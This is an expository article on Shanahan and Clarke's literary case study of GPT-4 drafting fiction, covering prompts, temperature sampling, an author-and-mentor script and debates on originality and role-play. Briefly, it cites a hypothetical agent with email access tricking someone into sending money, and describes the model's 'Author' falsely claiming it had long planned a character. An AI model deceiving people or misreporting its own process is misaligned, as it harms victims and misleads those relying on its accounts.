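# Murray Shanahan and Catherine Clarke's literary study of creativity in large language models

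## The study and its method

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective* (2023), the artificial intelligence researcher Murray Shanahan and the cultural historian Catherine Clarke present a case study of machine-written fiction. Over a few days in June 2023, they used OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 to draft passages for an imagined time-travel novel. They then criticised the passages much as they might have criticised a human writer's. They concluded that the model could produce literary text with some novelty and value, and that its results were more sophisticated when the prompting was.

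Shanahan is Professor of Cognitive Robotics at Imperial College London and a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind. His Imperial biography lists publications ranging from logic and robotics to the philosophy of mind. He did this work at Imperial, on a model made by a competitor of DeepMind, and he understood how it produced text. Clarke directs a research centre at the University of London's Institute of Historical Research. She has spent her career studying how writing works, and writes mainly about medieval literature, history and places. Her University of London staff profile lists a talk from 1 June 2023 on using AI to revisit gaps in the historical archive, so she was already thinking about these systems when the experiments began.

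Shanahan and Clarke released the paper as a preprint at the end of November 2023. It had not yet been peer reviewed when the magazine Nautilus covered it, and no reviewed version seems to have appeared since. The bibliography *Murray Shanahan*, which runs to 2025, lists journal versions of two of his other papers on LLMs from the same period, but only the preprint of this one. Clarke's profile does not list the paper.

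### The novel and the model

The novel, "A Suffolk Tale", is unwritten but has the beginnings of a plot. Effie is a young servant in a Suffolk village in the 16th century. She works for a landowner whose eldest son, George, has what a modern doctor would call schizophrenia. George lives apart from his family in a cottage across the green, where servants from the household look after him. He is kind to Effie and makes up strange stories that she likes, and the cottage is her refuge from the big house, where people mistreat her. As the book opens, she has finished cleaning the cottage, but instead of going back as she should, she crawls into a cupboard, falls asleep, and wakes in the 21st century.

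Shanahan and Clarke wanted only fragments from near the start of this story: the opening paragraph, Effie's awakening, and her first encounters outside the cottage. (Nautilus described the object of their criticism as a "full-length work", which it was not.)

Most of their prompts begin with a synopsis like the one above. A prompt is the text that a user gives to an LLM, and a completion is the text that the model produces in response. The way an LLM produces text helps explain why a synopsis should lead to a scene. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) defines an LLM, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, and repeating this process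 can produce a paragraph or a chapter.

In a well-known example from Shanahan's earlier paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), an LLM given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" may respond with "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow those words, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, though the question seems to be about a historical event. The same procedure works for Frodo's return to the Shire, which happened only in a book, so the mechanism needs no special mode for fiction.

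The study's first prompt gives a synopsis of a novel, followed by the sentence "This is the novel's opening paragraph." An opening paragraph would ordinarily follow such a sentence, and GPT-4 produced one. In his overview *Large Language Models*, Shanahan recalls that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, caught his attention because it could continue a pattern from a handful of examples in the prompt. A paragraph of sample prose can convey style in the same way, by giving the model a pattern to continue. Shanahan and Clarke's prompts combine such samples with background, instructions and critical comment on the samples. They tried three set-ups: a conversation with ChatGPT, direct access to GPT-4 with the randomness of its word choice turned up, and a script in which the model continued the parts of both an author and a mentor.

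### Reading as critics

Shanahan and Clarke analysed the results by close reading, the detailed interpretation of a passage through its words, imagery, syntax and form. For example, GPT-4's first attempt at the opening contains the lines "It was a sanctuary. It was George's sanctuary. But it was also hers." Shanahan and Clarke identify the three-part rhythm, find it again elsewhere in the same response, and point out that the prompt contained no request for it or example of it. They add that the rhythm usually serves to underline a contrast.

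Critics often read a text closely to understand how it works, without judging its quality. Shanahan and Clarke count this as an advantage because it widens evaluation beyond a single scale of "value". But a close reading does not produce a number that someone else can check, and two good critics may read the same line differently.

Shanahan and Clarke use the critical term "focalisation", which means telling a story within the limits of what one character perceives and knows. Effie, a servant from the 1500s who wakes in modern Suffolk, has never seen a car and has no word for one, so the narration of her awakening would break focalisation if it mentioned a car. One of GPT-4's versions has "a strange carriage with no horses" instead. Such a lapse could easily go unnoticed in a story set entirely in the present, but this plot gives the model a chance to make one in almost every sentence.

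### Why one case and not a benchmark

LLMs are usually assessed with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Shanahan and Clarke chose a different method for several reasons.

The main difficulty is that OpenAI has not published the text on which it trained GPT-4, so an outsider who gives the model a standard public test cannot tell whether a good answer generalises from that text or merely retrieves part of it. The difference matters a great deal for fiction, where a striking paragraph is much less impressive if someone else had already written it. Shanahan and Clarke argue that, without access to the data, the only remedy is to devise prompts that are very unlikely to resemble anything in it except in broad terms. They wrote theirs from scratch, and the combination of Effie, George, the cottage and the cupboard was, as far as anyone can tell, new.

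The new prompt makes it unlikely that GPT-4 copied a whole scene, but gives much weaker assurance about any single phrase. Shanahan and Clarke concede that the narrative arc, period setting, character types, styles and kinds of imagery are all familiar at an abstract level. One response describes stories held in the grain of wood "like insects in amber", a simile that could have come from any number of places, and they report no search for earlier uses of the model's phrases. As they note, the paper's contents could enter the training data of later models once it was public, so nobody can now repeat the test with the same prompts and the same confidence.

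A second reason is that benchmark scores tend to merge several dimensions of performance and then average over many examples, which obscures how much the examples differ. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a later project in large-scale story evaluation. Open-ended narratives have no correct answer to check against, so it tests how well automated judges agree with human preferences, using 2,480 labelled comparisons between pairs of stories from Reddit. Each label records which story won, but it leaves out details a close reader would notice, such as one astonishing image in the losing story's paragraph of clichés. However, unlike a single case, 2,480 comparisons can support a statement about how often something happens.

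The third reason is interaction. Shanahan and Clarke say that a good way to get a feel for a dialogue agent (an LLM set up to take turns with a user) is to probe it, look for strengths and weaknesses in the response, choose the next probe accordingly, and repeat. In the study's first exchange, GPT-4 opened with Effie polishing a table and went on to lay out her whole situation. The user then asked for one paragraph only, starting from a striking image of the cupboard door, and told the model not to reveal too much. No fixed list of questions could have contained that request, because the request depended on what the model had just produced.

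Shanahan and Clarke consider a compromise in which human evaluators, preferably experts, use a system and fill in a survey on how collaborative, helpful or immersive they found it. They like this approach, but they say a fixed questionnaire will inevitably miss some of what was distinctive in each session.

Basing prompts on the model's earlier responses has a drawback. At one point the user asked for a fragment of Effie's inner monologue. GPT-4's first response already contained hints of her inner voice, and Shanahan and Clarke wonder whether those hints unconsciously influenced the request. If so, the investigator was partly following the system he was testing. A benchmark avoids this problem because its prompts don't depend on the model's answers.

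Shanahan and Clarke write that even a complex case study "can only reveal so much" about an AI system, and they offer theirs as a complement to quantitative work. They also cite the creativity researcher Margaret Boden, who held that the useful question is which aspects of a system are creative, and why. In her view, creativity is neither all-or-none nor a matter of degree. A single case study is better suited to Boden's question than to showing how GPT-4 performs in general.

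### What the authors chose to judge

Shanahan and Clarke use the four Ps, a framework that separates four perspectives on creativity, to specify which aspects they were examining. The framework goes back to a 1961 article by Rhodes. Researchers in computational creativity, the branch of AI that builds and assesses systems meant to produce creative work, have since adopted it.

- Person, or producer, is whoever or whatever gets the credit. Here there are two candidates, the human user and the LLM-based system.
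- Process is what they do. On the machine's side it is next-word prediction. On the human's side it includes thinking and composing prompts, and the exchanges between the two belong here as well.
- Product is the outcome. Shanahan and Clarke restrict it to text intended for the novel, and leave out drafts and commentary.
- Press, or environment, is the social and cultural setting that shapes how people receive the work. The synopsis announces a genre, a period and a style, and readers will judge the fragments by the standards that go with them.

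The study concentrates on the product for two reasons. It aimed to explore what current LLMs can do, and literary criticism has an established practice of studying a text without reference to its author's intentions or motives. This is convenient for machine-written prose, since a critic can examine what a metaphor does in a paragraph without first deciding whether GPT-4 meant anything by it. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi use the term "functionalist" for this kind of approach, which looks at the observable characteristics of creative outputs, and distinguish it from an ontological approach. They also warn that conclusions about whether such systems are creative depend heavily on the definitions and evaluation methods used.

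There is some tension between the aim and the practice, however. A reader can judge a paragraph without knowing who wrote it, but a claim about what GPT-4 can do requires some idea of which parts GPT-4 contributed, and the product alone does not show this. For instance, the user proposed that Effie had seen a lamb born that day, that the cupboard was like the womb, and that its door was inviting her back in, and the response that followed included all three ideas. Shanahan and Clarke acknowledge that their fragments came out of "a complex interplay of human and computer influences". They add that the distinction between product and process disappears in the author-and-mentor experiment, where text from the first conversation became part of the prompt. Identifying GPT-4's contributions therefore requires reading the prompts and completions side by side.

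### Safeguards and gaps

Shanahan and Clarke's appendix contains every prompt and response, complete and verbatim, including the spelling mistakes in the user's messages. One prompt was sent with garbled sentences, and they print it as sent, followed by a corrected version. The responses are either the first that GPT-4 generated for a given prompt or the full set.

This last point matters because the software picks each token partly at random. The same prompt yields different text each time, so a patient researcher could draw fifty paragraphs and publish the best. Shanahan later made a selection of this kind himself. For *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a close reading of a fictional Buddhist scripture, Shanahan, Das and Thurman had an OpenAI model generate four texts and chose one for its "striking imagery and apparent depth". They were open about this, and a hand-picked example suited their question,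 which was whether such a text could have meaning. A hand-picked example would have suited the 2023 study much less well, because the question then was what the model could produce.

Still, the rule against picking responses left the user room to shape the text. The user was Shanahan, one of the two people assessing the experiment. He sent nine messages, most of them asking for another version of the same opening. Each response was the first to its message, but by the ninth his prompts and feedback had steered the text a long way towards what he wanted. He also had an expert's knowledge of how such systems respond, and a less practised user might have got much duller prose. Clarke made a related point to Nautilus, saying that productive prompts depend on "human expertise and craft".

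The study had no blind readers. Shanahan and Clarke set out to read the passages without regard to authorship, but they knew throughout that a machine had generated them, which could have made their judgments more or less generous. They do not report independent readings by other critics, so we can't tell how far others would have agreed with them.

Shanahan and Clarke also had no human text for comparison, since no novelist wrote Effie's awakening from the synopsis that GPT-4 received. The closest text in the study is a version of the opening paragraph that they wrote for the second experiment, drawing on GPT-4's drafts. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) shows one way to get a comparison text. It is also a case study of a single work, and it compares a person's writing of an original poem with an LLM's generation of a poem from the same prompt.

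## The three writing experiments

### Creative dialogue

The first experiment was a conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's dialogue agent built on GPT-4. Shanahan pasted in the synopsis and the sentence announcing the opening paragraph. He then acted as the mentor, with ChatGPT as the author, and sent the opening back with suggestions whenever he wanted something better.

ChatGPT's first answer runs to several paragraphs and begins with Effie's "pale, work-roughened hands" smoothing a table that gleams "under her diligent ministrations". Shanahan and Clarke judged it competent. The period and the characters are right, and the vocabulary suits them, though it is a little grand. The prose is ornate. Many of the verbs have an adverb, and the adjectives often come in pairs ("warm, mellow glow", "small, cozy cupboard", "soft, faded blankets"). They liked how Effie's fear shows in her body, as when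 a thought makes her shoulder hunch "in instinctive defense". They also noticed the narration slipping into a plainer voice that seems to be her own: "Just a moment to be Effie, not the housemaid, not the caretaker".

Shanahan wanted something less explanatory and repeatedly told ChatGPT to avoid cliché. In one of these messages, he also asked it to "gesture at the style of John Banville, with a hint of Henry James", two novelists known for finely worked sentences. The response still used stock phrases, including "destiny's hand", "frozen in time" and a "ceaseless ebb and flow". It also described Effie tracing the patterns in the cupboard door "with a reverence akin to an acolyte before a sacred relic". Shanahan and Clarke find this image astonishing and its juxtaposition with the stock phrases jarring, though another critic might consider the image a cliché too.

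The failure probably occurs because an LLM favours likely words. Each word in a cliché makes the next one easy to guess, so the model will drift towards clichés unless something in the prompt steers it elsewhere. The instruction "Avoid cliches" doesn't include an alternative. Shanahan had more success when he supplied an image.

For example, he proposed that the knots and wrinkles in the door should remind Effie of the swirls and eddies where the ford meets the bank. He wanted to contrast the two, since "the water is alive" and the wood is "dead and lifeless". After one attempt, he asked for some inner monologue, perhaps influenced by Virginia Woolf, whose novels often follow a character's drifting thoughts. In the next version, Effie wonders whether the lively water is also silent and the silent wood "so full of stories". The passage then describes her as a stream too, somewhere between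 youthful "effervescence" and "the indelible marks of time".

Shanahan and Clarke consider this metaphor sophisticated because a reader has to interpret it in stages. A stream flows, whereas Effie is caught in the flow of time, and she also has a stream's depths, "swirling with her own unspoken stories". The response also departs from the prompt by giving memories to wood that Shanahan had called dead. This is the best evidence in the first experiment that the model could add an idea as well as carry one out. The wording is weaker than the idea. "The indelible marks of time" is a stock phrase much like "destiny's hand", and writers have long compared time to a stream.

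A separate request for a "free-form and natural" monologue fragment changed the style much more. The sentences break up, trail off into ellipses and turn into questions ("I should … I should go, shouldn't I?"). Shanahan and Clarke thought this was effective. They were less comfortable with naming authors in the prompts, which they said risked parody or, worse, appropriation. Banville is alive, and they did not know whether GPT-4's training data included his books. They saw no danger, though, that anyone would mistake the results for his work.

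In Shanahan's lambing prompt, the newborn lamb was "still dripping with gore" as it entered a hostile world. ChatGPT's version has Effie recall "the raw miracle of birth imprinted on her mind's eye" and places her, like the lamb, "on the precipice between two worlds", the cottage and the manor house. ChatGPT applies the comparison correctly and adds the link to the manor house itself, but it leaves out the blood and explains the purpose of the image.

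In the opening paragraph that Shanahan and Clarke wrote themselves for the second experiment, the lamb is again "still dripping with gore" and again faces a hostile world full of strange sensations. These phrases come from Shanahan's prompt, and ChatGPT's rewording of them does not appear.

Shanahan and Clarke were more impressed by the model's control of focalisation. They quote "strange carriage with no horses", which Nautilus also picked out, when discussing the dialogue, but GPT-4 wrote it in the second experiment, in its account of Effie's awakening. Elsewhere she hears machines "humming like distant insects", suspects "some witch's curse", and sees people with "their faces illuminated by glowing rectangles held in their hands". Shanahan and Clarke call this description of phones crude and awkward, but it includes only what a 16th-century servant could observe. They found that GPT-4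 kept to this limit across many responses.

### Raising the temperature

For the second experiment, Shanahan and Clarke used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, an interface for programmers. This let them adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. ChatGPT users could not ordinarily change the temperature because OpenAI fixed it.

At each step an LLM computes a score for every token that might come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, as Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024):

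p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability and T is the temperature. The sum runs over all candidate tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, the default, the formula leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, as *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) notes. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. GPT-4 accepted values from 0 to 2.

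Suppose that only three words are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At the five temperatures that Shanahan and Clarke tried, their chances would be:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 69.6% | 22.9% | 7.5% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1.2 | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| 1.3 | 59.6% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| 1.4 | 57.8% | 28.3% | 13.9% |

The order of the words never changes, but the least likely one comes up almost twice as often at 1.4 as at 0.9.

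Words further down the list gain far more. By the formula, a word scoring ten points below the favourite is about 1/67,000 as likely as the favourite at 0.9 and about 1/1,300 as likely at 1.4, roughly a fiftyfold rise. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them are far down the list at any step, so together they can make up a fair share of the choices. Each odd choice then becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. When Peeperkorn and colleagues ran their own model at high temperatures, they limited it to the fifty likeliest tokens at each step because the quality of the text otherwise deteriorates quickly.

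Some tokens are pieces of words, so a high temperature can also produce words that don't exist. The model can add an unusual ending to a piece, or add the same ending twice.

The prompt for this experiment imitated a critical study of the finished novel. It began with a new account of the story, with praise for the "critically lauded opening paragraph" and its blend of Banville's style and James's sensibility. The human-written paragraph with the lamb followed, introduced as worth quoting in full. A last passage of criticism introduced the second paragraph, in which Effie wakes, as also worth quoting in full. The prompt ended there, where the quotation would begin.

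At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4 produced orderly prose. Effie wakes to "a muted sunlight", pushes open the cupboard door, and sees the same village green with people moving at "an unfamiliar pace and purpose". She clings to the thought of the lamb and its "primordial expulsion from warmth and safety", which echoes the opening paragraph, where the lamb is "cast out of the womb like Eve". The default setting of 1.0 is numerically close to 0.9, and Shanahan and Clarke attribute no particular line to it in their commentary.

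At 1.2 the biblical imagery begins to take over. Effie longs for "the innocence of the first lamb born" and "the guiltlessness of the first sin", and finds herself "extradited into a new purgatory". Shanahan and Clarke point out that these phrases form a coherent field of meaning around Eden, birth and guilt. They had greatly admired how the model kept to Effie's point of view, but they say the language here already strains what a servant girl might plausibly think, and becomes less suitable as the passage goes on.

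At a temperature of 1.4, the syntax breaks down too. In the response that Shanahan and Clarke analyse at length, Effie wakes "even though time deftly but unnumbingly lined it from another that morning", and a long paragraph continues in this way. They compare the response to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel full of puns and invented words, and ask what happens if a critic takes the response seriously.

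In "Bewildered, wide-eyed questions echo in chambers vastly reformatory in magnitude", adjectives that would normally describe Effie describe her questions instead, and "reformatory" suggests guilt and correction. The phrase "wiled away oblivinging" seems to combine whiling away time with a wile, or trick, and "oblivinging" contains both "oblivion" and "living", which suits a woman who has outlived everyone she knew by sleeping through five centuries. Shanahan and Clarke also noticed a cluster of negative prefixes, many of them non-standard. "Untell story yearned" might hint at a servant whose voice doesn't count, and the "dislit resting boundary" might be the cupboard or the threshold between two times. They hear a possible echo of Cicero's "O tempora, o mores" in "oh-tempus". A different response at 1.4 compares Effie to "a ripened seed attempting to stretch back into the curve that it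 yearns", an image they found astonishing and one that is easier to admire without explanation.

These readings are ingenious, but it's hard to know how much of what they find is in the text. The prompt had already called for "a dreamscape of near-hallucinogenic quality" and a world that Effie can't understand, so almost any disorder in the prose could be read as hers. If she had been calmly laying a table, "oblivinging" would look much more like a mistake. A useful check would have been to give the same critics a passage with invented words inserted at random and see whether they found as much meaning in it. Shanahan and Clarke don't report such a test, but they do insist that the invented words fit the sense of the surrounding text, which random syllables would not.

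The response at temperature 1.3 breaks into stray capitals, which makes a sympathetic reading harder, and Shanahan and Clarke print it without discussing it. It may simply be broken, and if so, the passages at 1.4 may be interesting partly by chance. There are too few samples at each setting to tell which features come from the temperature and which from random sampling.

Shanahan and Clarke acknowledge that the 1.4 passages have obvious defects in intelligibility, tone, syntax and vocabulary, and think it unlikely that anyone could use them unchanged, except in very radical and experimental work. They recommend the passages as provocations, from which a writer might take a metaphor, a coinage or a formal idea. The doubts above don't undermine this modest recommendation, because the writer decides whether to keep a word like "oblivinging", and it doesn't matter much whether it was an accident.

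Developers can no longer repeat this experiment on some leading models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also requires developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Multi-voice generation

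Several responses in the second experiment contained more than the paragraph of fiction. The prompt had switched between criticism and quotation, and GPT-4 sometimes finished the quotation and continued as the critic, explaining for instance that "Throughout the novel, Effie struggles to comprehend" what has happened to her. Shanahan and Clarke deliberately used this behavior in the third experiment.

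Shanahan and Clarke edited the conversation from the first experiment into a transcript, labelling Shanahan's messages "Mentor:" and ChatGPT's replies "Author:". They added a further prompt at the end, setting the direction of the story, and gave the whole text to GPT-4 through the API. The model continued the transcript, writing the Mentor's comments, the Author's answers and the passages of the novel. It produced the continuation in six instalments, and Shanahan and Clarke fed the text back to it each time without adding any more suggestions.

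GPT-4 critiqued its own output because it was continuing a document in which a mentor responds to an author's drafts. Nautilus incorrectly reported that the researchers had "instructed" the bot to do so.

Shanahan and Clarke supplied the most striking image in the fiction that followed their final prompt, in which Effie was to come across an electric car and see it as a whale. GPT-4 described something "monstrous and yet serene" that glides across her path, "curving like a mighty whale" but with "no flesh, no blubber, no discernible life". GPT-4 itself added that Effie knows of whales from "her grandmother's fireside tales", which neatly explains how a servant in a Suffolk village could make the comparison.

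After the whale passage, the Mentor, now written by GPT-4, praises the work and suggests, "Try to introduce a new character in this setting." The character, it says, might be related to George or come from the future. The Author replies, "There is a character I've had in mind for a while", and describes Margaret, "a mysterious lady of surprising youth and vitality despite her silver streaked hair", who comes from the future and has somehow been displaced into Effie's world. With the Mentor's encouragement, the Author then writes the paragraph in which Effie first meets her.

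The prompts don't mention Margaret or suggest adding a new character. Shanahan and Clarke regard her as a significant intervention in the plot because, as a traveller from the future, she is an effective counterpart to Effie, who has been displaced from the past. They later use the episode as their main evidence of autonomy.

The prompt did, however, contain the kind of request that led to her. The transcript was full of messages in which a mentor reacts to a draft and then asks for something else, and one began "Let's introduce some new imagery." A model continuing that transcript would likely produce another request for something new. GPT-4 made the new element a character and supplied everything about her. The Author claims to have had her in mind for a while, but she appears nowhere earlier in the transcript, so the claim is simply what an author might say at that point.

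The Mentor's comments vary in quality. Some could apply to any piece of writing, such as "Your descriptions are very nuanced and detailed" and "now, let's strengthen the language". Shanahan and Clarke describe these as a plausible imitation of how people give feedback, but without the detail. Other comments respond to specific parts of the text. The Mentor singles out "a time traveller standing her ground in a foreign era", a phrase that appears word for word in the Author's preceding paragraph, because it hints at Effie's resilience. It also says that the play between reality and Effie's mental state "adds ambiguity", a fair remark about a passage in which she can't tell whether the whale comes from the sea or from her own unravelling mind.

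Shanahan and Clarke suggest that LLMs might therefore help teach skills such as creative writing, as well as convey facts. Judging by the evidence they quote, the Mentor would be an encouraging but not very demanding teacher. It calls the whale passage "solid work, very convincing" and moves on to the next task, whereas Shanahan had kept asking for new versions of a single opening paragraph.

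## What the authors argue about originality and role-play

Shanahan and Clarke used close reading to establish what a sentence does. To discuss creativity, they also used four criteria from the field of computational creativity: autonomy, novelty, value and surprise.

### Applying the four criteria

Shanahan and Clarke define autonomy as a system's ability to make decisions and act on them without human intervention. They don't assume that more autonomy is better. They want a tool that helps people write things they could not easily write alone, so they want the human to still be able to guide, veto, select and edit.

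Shanahan and Clarke's evidence for autonomy is the character Margaret. They say one hallmark of autonomy is that a system sets its own goal, makes a plan and follows it. They count the Mentor's suggestion of a new character as the goal and the Author's description of Margaret as the plan. GPT-4 did follow the plan: its paragraph includes the silver-streaked hair, the family tie to George and the gift for Effie from that description.

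The sequence of steps, however, was already in the prompt. Near the end of the human-written part, the Mentor asks, "What do you want to work on next?" The Author describes the scene with the electric car, and the Mentor replies, "Show me the paragraph where this part begins." GPT-4 took over there, wrote the scene, and then followed the same steps for Margaret, including the Mentor's request to "show me how you'd introduce Margaret in a paragraph". So GPT-4 had a worked example of describing a scene and then writing it, which it repeated with new content. The choice of content still counts as a decision under Shanahan and Clarke's definition, but the episode is much weaker evidence of planning than it first looks.

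On value, they say that Margaret suits the story and that her relationship with Effie could develop in several interesting directions. This seems a little generous. According to the Author's plan, Margaret comes from the future and is out of place in "Effie's world". But Effie has just woken in the 21st century, where a woman carrying a small device for messages and pictures would be ordinary. Either Margaret comes from a later century or GPT-4 has made a mistake about when the scene takes place. A novelist could fix this, and might even use it to improve the story, but it is an awkward slip in a time-travel plot.

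Margaret's combination of attributes seems distinctive to Shanahan and Clarke, but they concede that this judgment is subjective and very hard to check when the training data are unknown. Even if they assumed that GPT-4 had learned from all the English literature on the internet, they would struggle to show that that literature contains no similar character.

Shanahan and Clarke have a better case with the words that GPT-4 invented at high temperature, such as "oblivinging" and "curtiding", than with Margaret, because they judge the same few words on both novelty and value. They argue that the words are new because no English dictionary contains them, and that they have some value because they fit the surrounding text. They think similar arguments apply to the unconventional grammar. But dictionaries leave out most misspellings and one-off coinages, so a word missing from all of them could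 still be somewhere on the web.

Shanahan and Clarke say they will consider GPT-4's contributions under each of the four criteria, but they discuss only three and never assess surprise. They do call the responses "unexpectedly sophisticated", and they open the paper with Alan Turing's remark that machines often took him by surprise. But they don't record what they expected before each run, so a reader can't tell how far the results departed from it. Their conclusion claims novelty, value and a degree of autonomy, but not surprise. Margaret would have been an interesting test, because the symmetry with Effie that they admire also makes her fairly predictable.

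### Whose goal was it?

Shanahan and Clarke interpret the author-and-mentor experiment through an idea that Shanahan helped develop a few months earlier. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, published in Nature, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) note that people naturally say a dialogue agent "knows" or "wants" something, and that prose avoiding such words is clumsy. Taken literally, though, the words exaggerate how much the system resembles a person. They therefore say that the agent plays a character who knows or wants things.

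This follows from how a developer can build a simple dialogue agent. Before the conversation, the developer adds hidden text that introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and gives a sample exchange, with a colon after each speaker's name. The LLM then continues the script and, if it has learned well from its training text, produces the sort of thing a person fitting the description might say. The user's messages also become part of the script, so they can extend the character or turn it into a quite different one. Shanahan and Clarke's transcript, with its "Mentor:" and "Author:" labels, has the same arrangement, except that the whole script is visible and the model plays both parts.

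It is a simplification to say that an LLM plays a single character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, because it has no fixed part to study in advance, as an actor in a scripted play does. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the text so far, some more probable than others, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this range of possible characters a superposition.

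They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a dialogue agent that says it has thought of an object usually hasn't. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the agent sometimes names a different object that also fits the answers.

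The Author's claim to have had Margaret in mind for a while works in the same way. If Shanahan and Clarke had regenerated the text from that point, the Author might well have made the same claim about a different character. They print only one continuation, so the paper doesn't include this test. Shanahan and colleagues mention an exception, where an agent writes its choice down in a hidden monologue. This exception has since become important because many newer models generate reasoning before they answer, so they could settle on a character well before announcing her.

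The role-play account makes the autonomy claim harder to defend. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue agent acts, but not "for itself". They also hold that the underlying simulator, the LLM plus the procedure for picking words, has no goals of its own, and that only the characters appear to have them. Yet just after invoking role-play, Shanahan and Clarke write that by alternating between the two roles "the system sets itself a goal".

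Within the fiction, no character sets their own goal. The Mentor gives the Author an assignment, and the Author accepts it. The goal is self-set only if we treat the two characters as one and attribute the goal to the system, but on the role-play account the system has no goals.

The claim is safer without the word "itself". GPT-4 made plot choices that no human had made, and the goal voiced by the Mentor shaped several hundred words of what followed. But there is no sign that this goal would have persisted in the system if the text had changed. If the user had added a line in which the Mentor decides that the book has enough characters, the Author would most likely have agreed, and Margaret would have disappeared. A human novelist can also drop a character, but may go on thinking about her for years.

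For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a model wants something or is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if an agent with access to email tricks someone into sending money, it is little consolation to the victim that the agent was only playing a role. Similarly, Margaret is in the text regardless of who wanted her there. A critic can judge the paragraph without considering who wanted her there, but someone who wants to call GPT-4 autonomous has to consider it.

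The account also may not fully fit GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on feedback about its answers. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which are LLMs before this fine-tuning. They say that its effect on the role-play metaphor is unclear, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. They add that the resulting guardrails can reduce a model's creativity, so the study may have understated what an unmodified GPT-4 could write.

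### Old books

Shanahan and Clarke's final argument about originality draws on Clarke's field. People usually judge LLM output by present-day standards, which favour originality over cliché. Shanahan and Clarke notice these standards in their own prompts, one of which describes the novel as "eschewing all science fiction conventions". They argue that these standards are specific to a culture and period, and that older literature offers other ways to think about creativity.

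In medieval Europe, prestigious writing relied heavily on existing texts and stories. A writer reworked an *auctor*, a respected author of the past, whose work carried *auctoritas*, or authority. In *The Parliament of Fowls*, Geoffrey Chaucer writes that new learning comes from "olde bokes" just as new corn comes from old fields every year. The critic Harold Bloom called the period "the giant age before the flood", before poets began to worry about how much they owed to their predecessors. Shanahan and Clarke think Bloom oversimplifies, because medieval authors always found room to innovate with their sources.

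Their other example is oral poetry. In the 1930s the American classicist Milman Parry studied Serbo-Croat oral poetry in Yugoslavia. He found signs that the Homeric poems were also composed orally, by poets who combined stock phrases and patterns in new ways. Francis Magoun later extended the idea to Old English poems such as *Beowulf*. A phrase that a modern reviewer would call hackneyed could be one of these poets' basic tools.

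Shanahan and Clarke warn against pushing the comparison between Chaucer and an LLM too far. It does answer one common objection, that a system like GPT-4 can't be creative because it recombines old text. Much of Chaucer's work also recombines old text, so the objection would apply to him too.

The history does less to show that GPT-4's output meets the older standards. A medieval poet's reworking gained authority from its source, but a reader can't identify the sources of GPT-4's similes. The history also doesn't excuse "destiny's hand" and "frozen in time". Shanahan had asked for prose without clichés, so those phrases failed by his standard, even if an oral poet might have accepted them.

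Shanahan and Clarke see consent as a limit on the parallel with older traditions, which were collaborative and rested on shared customs and an implicit social contract. LLM developers may take published and often copyrighted work without the writers' agreement, and the results may threaten those writers' living. Shanahan and Clarke say their research doesn't condone training on copyrighted material without permission, and that they don't endorse replacing human writers. The difference in consent is serious, though it bears more on whether the practice is fair than on whether the text is good.

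### Experience and intention

The habit of reading a text without regard to its author has a history. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people respond to generative AI with the same kinds of judgment that they bring to art in museums. Disciplines such as art history and art criticism developed these ways of interpreting to serve particular social functions. Because they aren't innate, Hullman and colleagues think people should be cautious about their reactions to a new medium. A method that works well for a novel by a dead author, whose intentions are merely hard to discover, may leave out something important when there may have been no intentions.

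Shanahan and Clarke concede that an LLM's creativity, "such as it is", doesn't come from the same source of experience as a person's. An LLM has no body, no biological needs and none of the motives that lead people to write. They expect many authors to refuse to use such tools for this reason. One detail they admire, the way Effie's fear shows in her hunched shoulders, illustrates the problem. GPT-4 has no shoulders and has never been afraid. It could write the sentence because people who had felt fear in their bodies had written about it.

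In *There's no such thing as AI art*, the philosopher Matravers argues that AI art lacks intention. He accepts that someone who enjoys a painting only for its beauty might not care who made it, but argues that art also connects its audience with another mind that deliberately created a meaning. In his view, an artist stakes something on each decision, while an AI stakes nothing and merely averages out its training data.

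"Averaging" is a poor description of a process that produced "oblivinging", but the rest of Matravers's argument doesn't depend on it, and Shanahan and Clarke could accept most of that argument. They claim that the text is novel, has value and is worth critical study, while Matravers denies that such an object would be art. These positions conflict only if a text's value has to include contact with the mind behind it. For some readers it does, and a close reading can't prove them wrong. The text's mixed authorship also complicates the question. Effie's comparison of the cupboard to a womb has a human intention behind it, because Shanahan proposed it.

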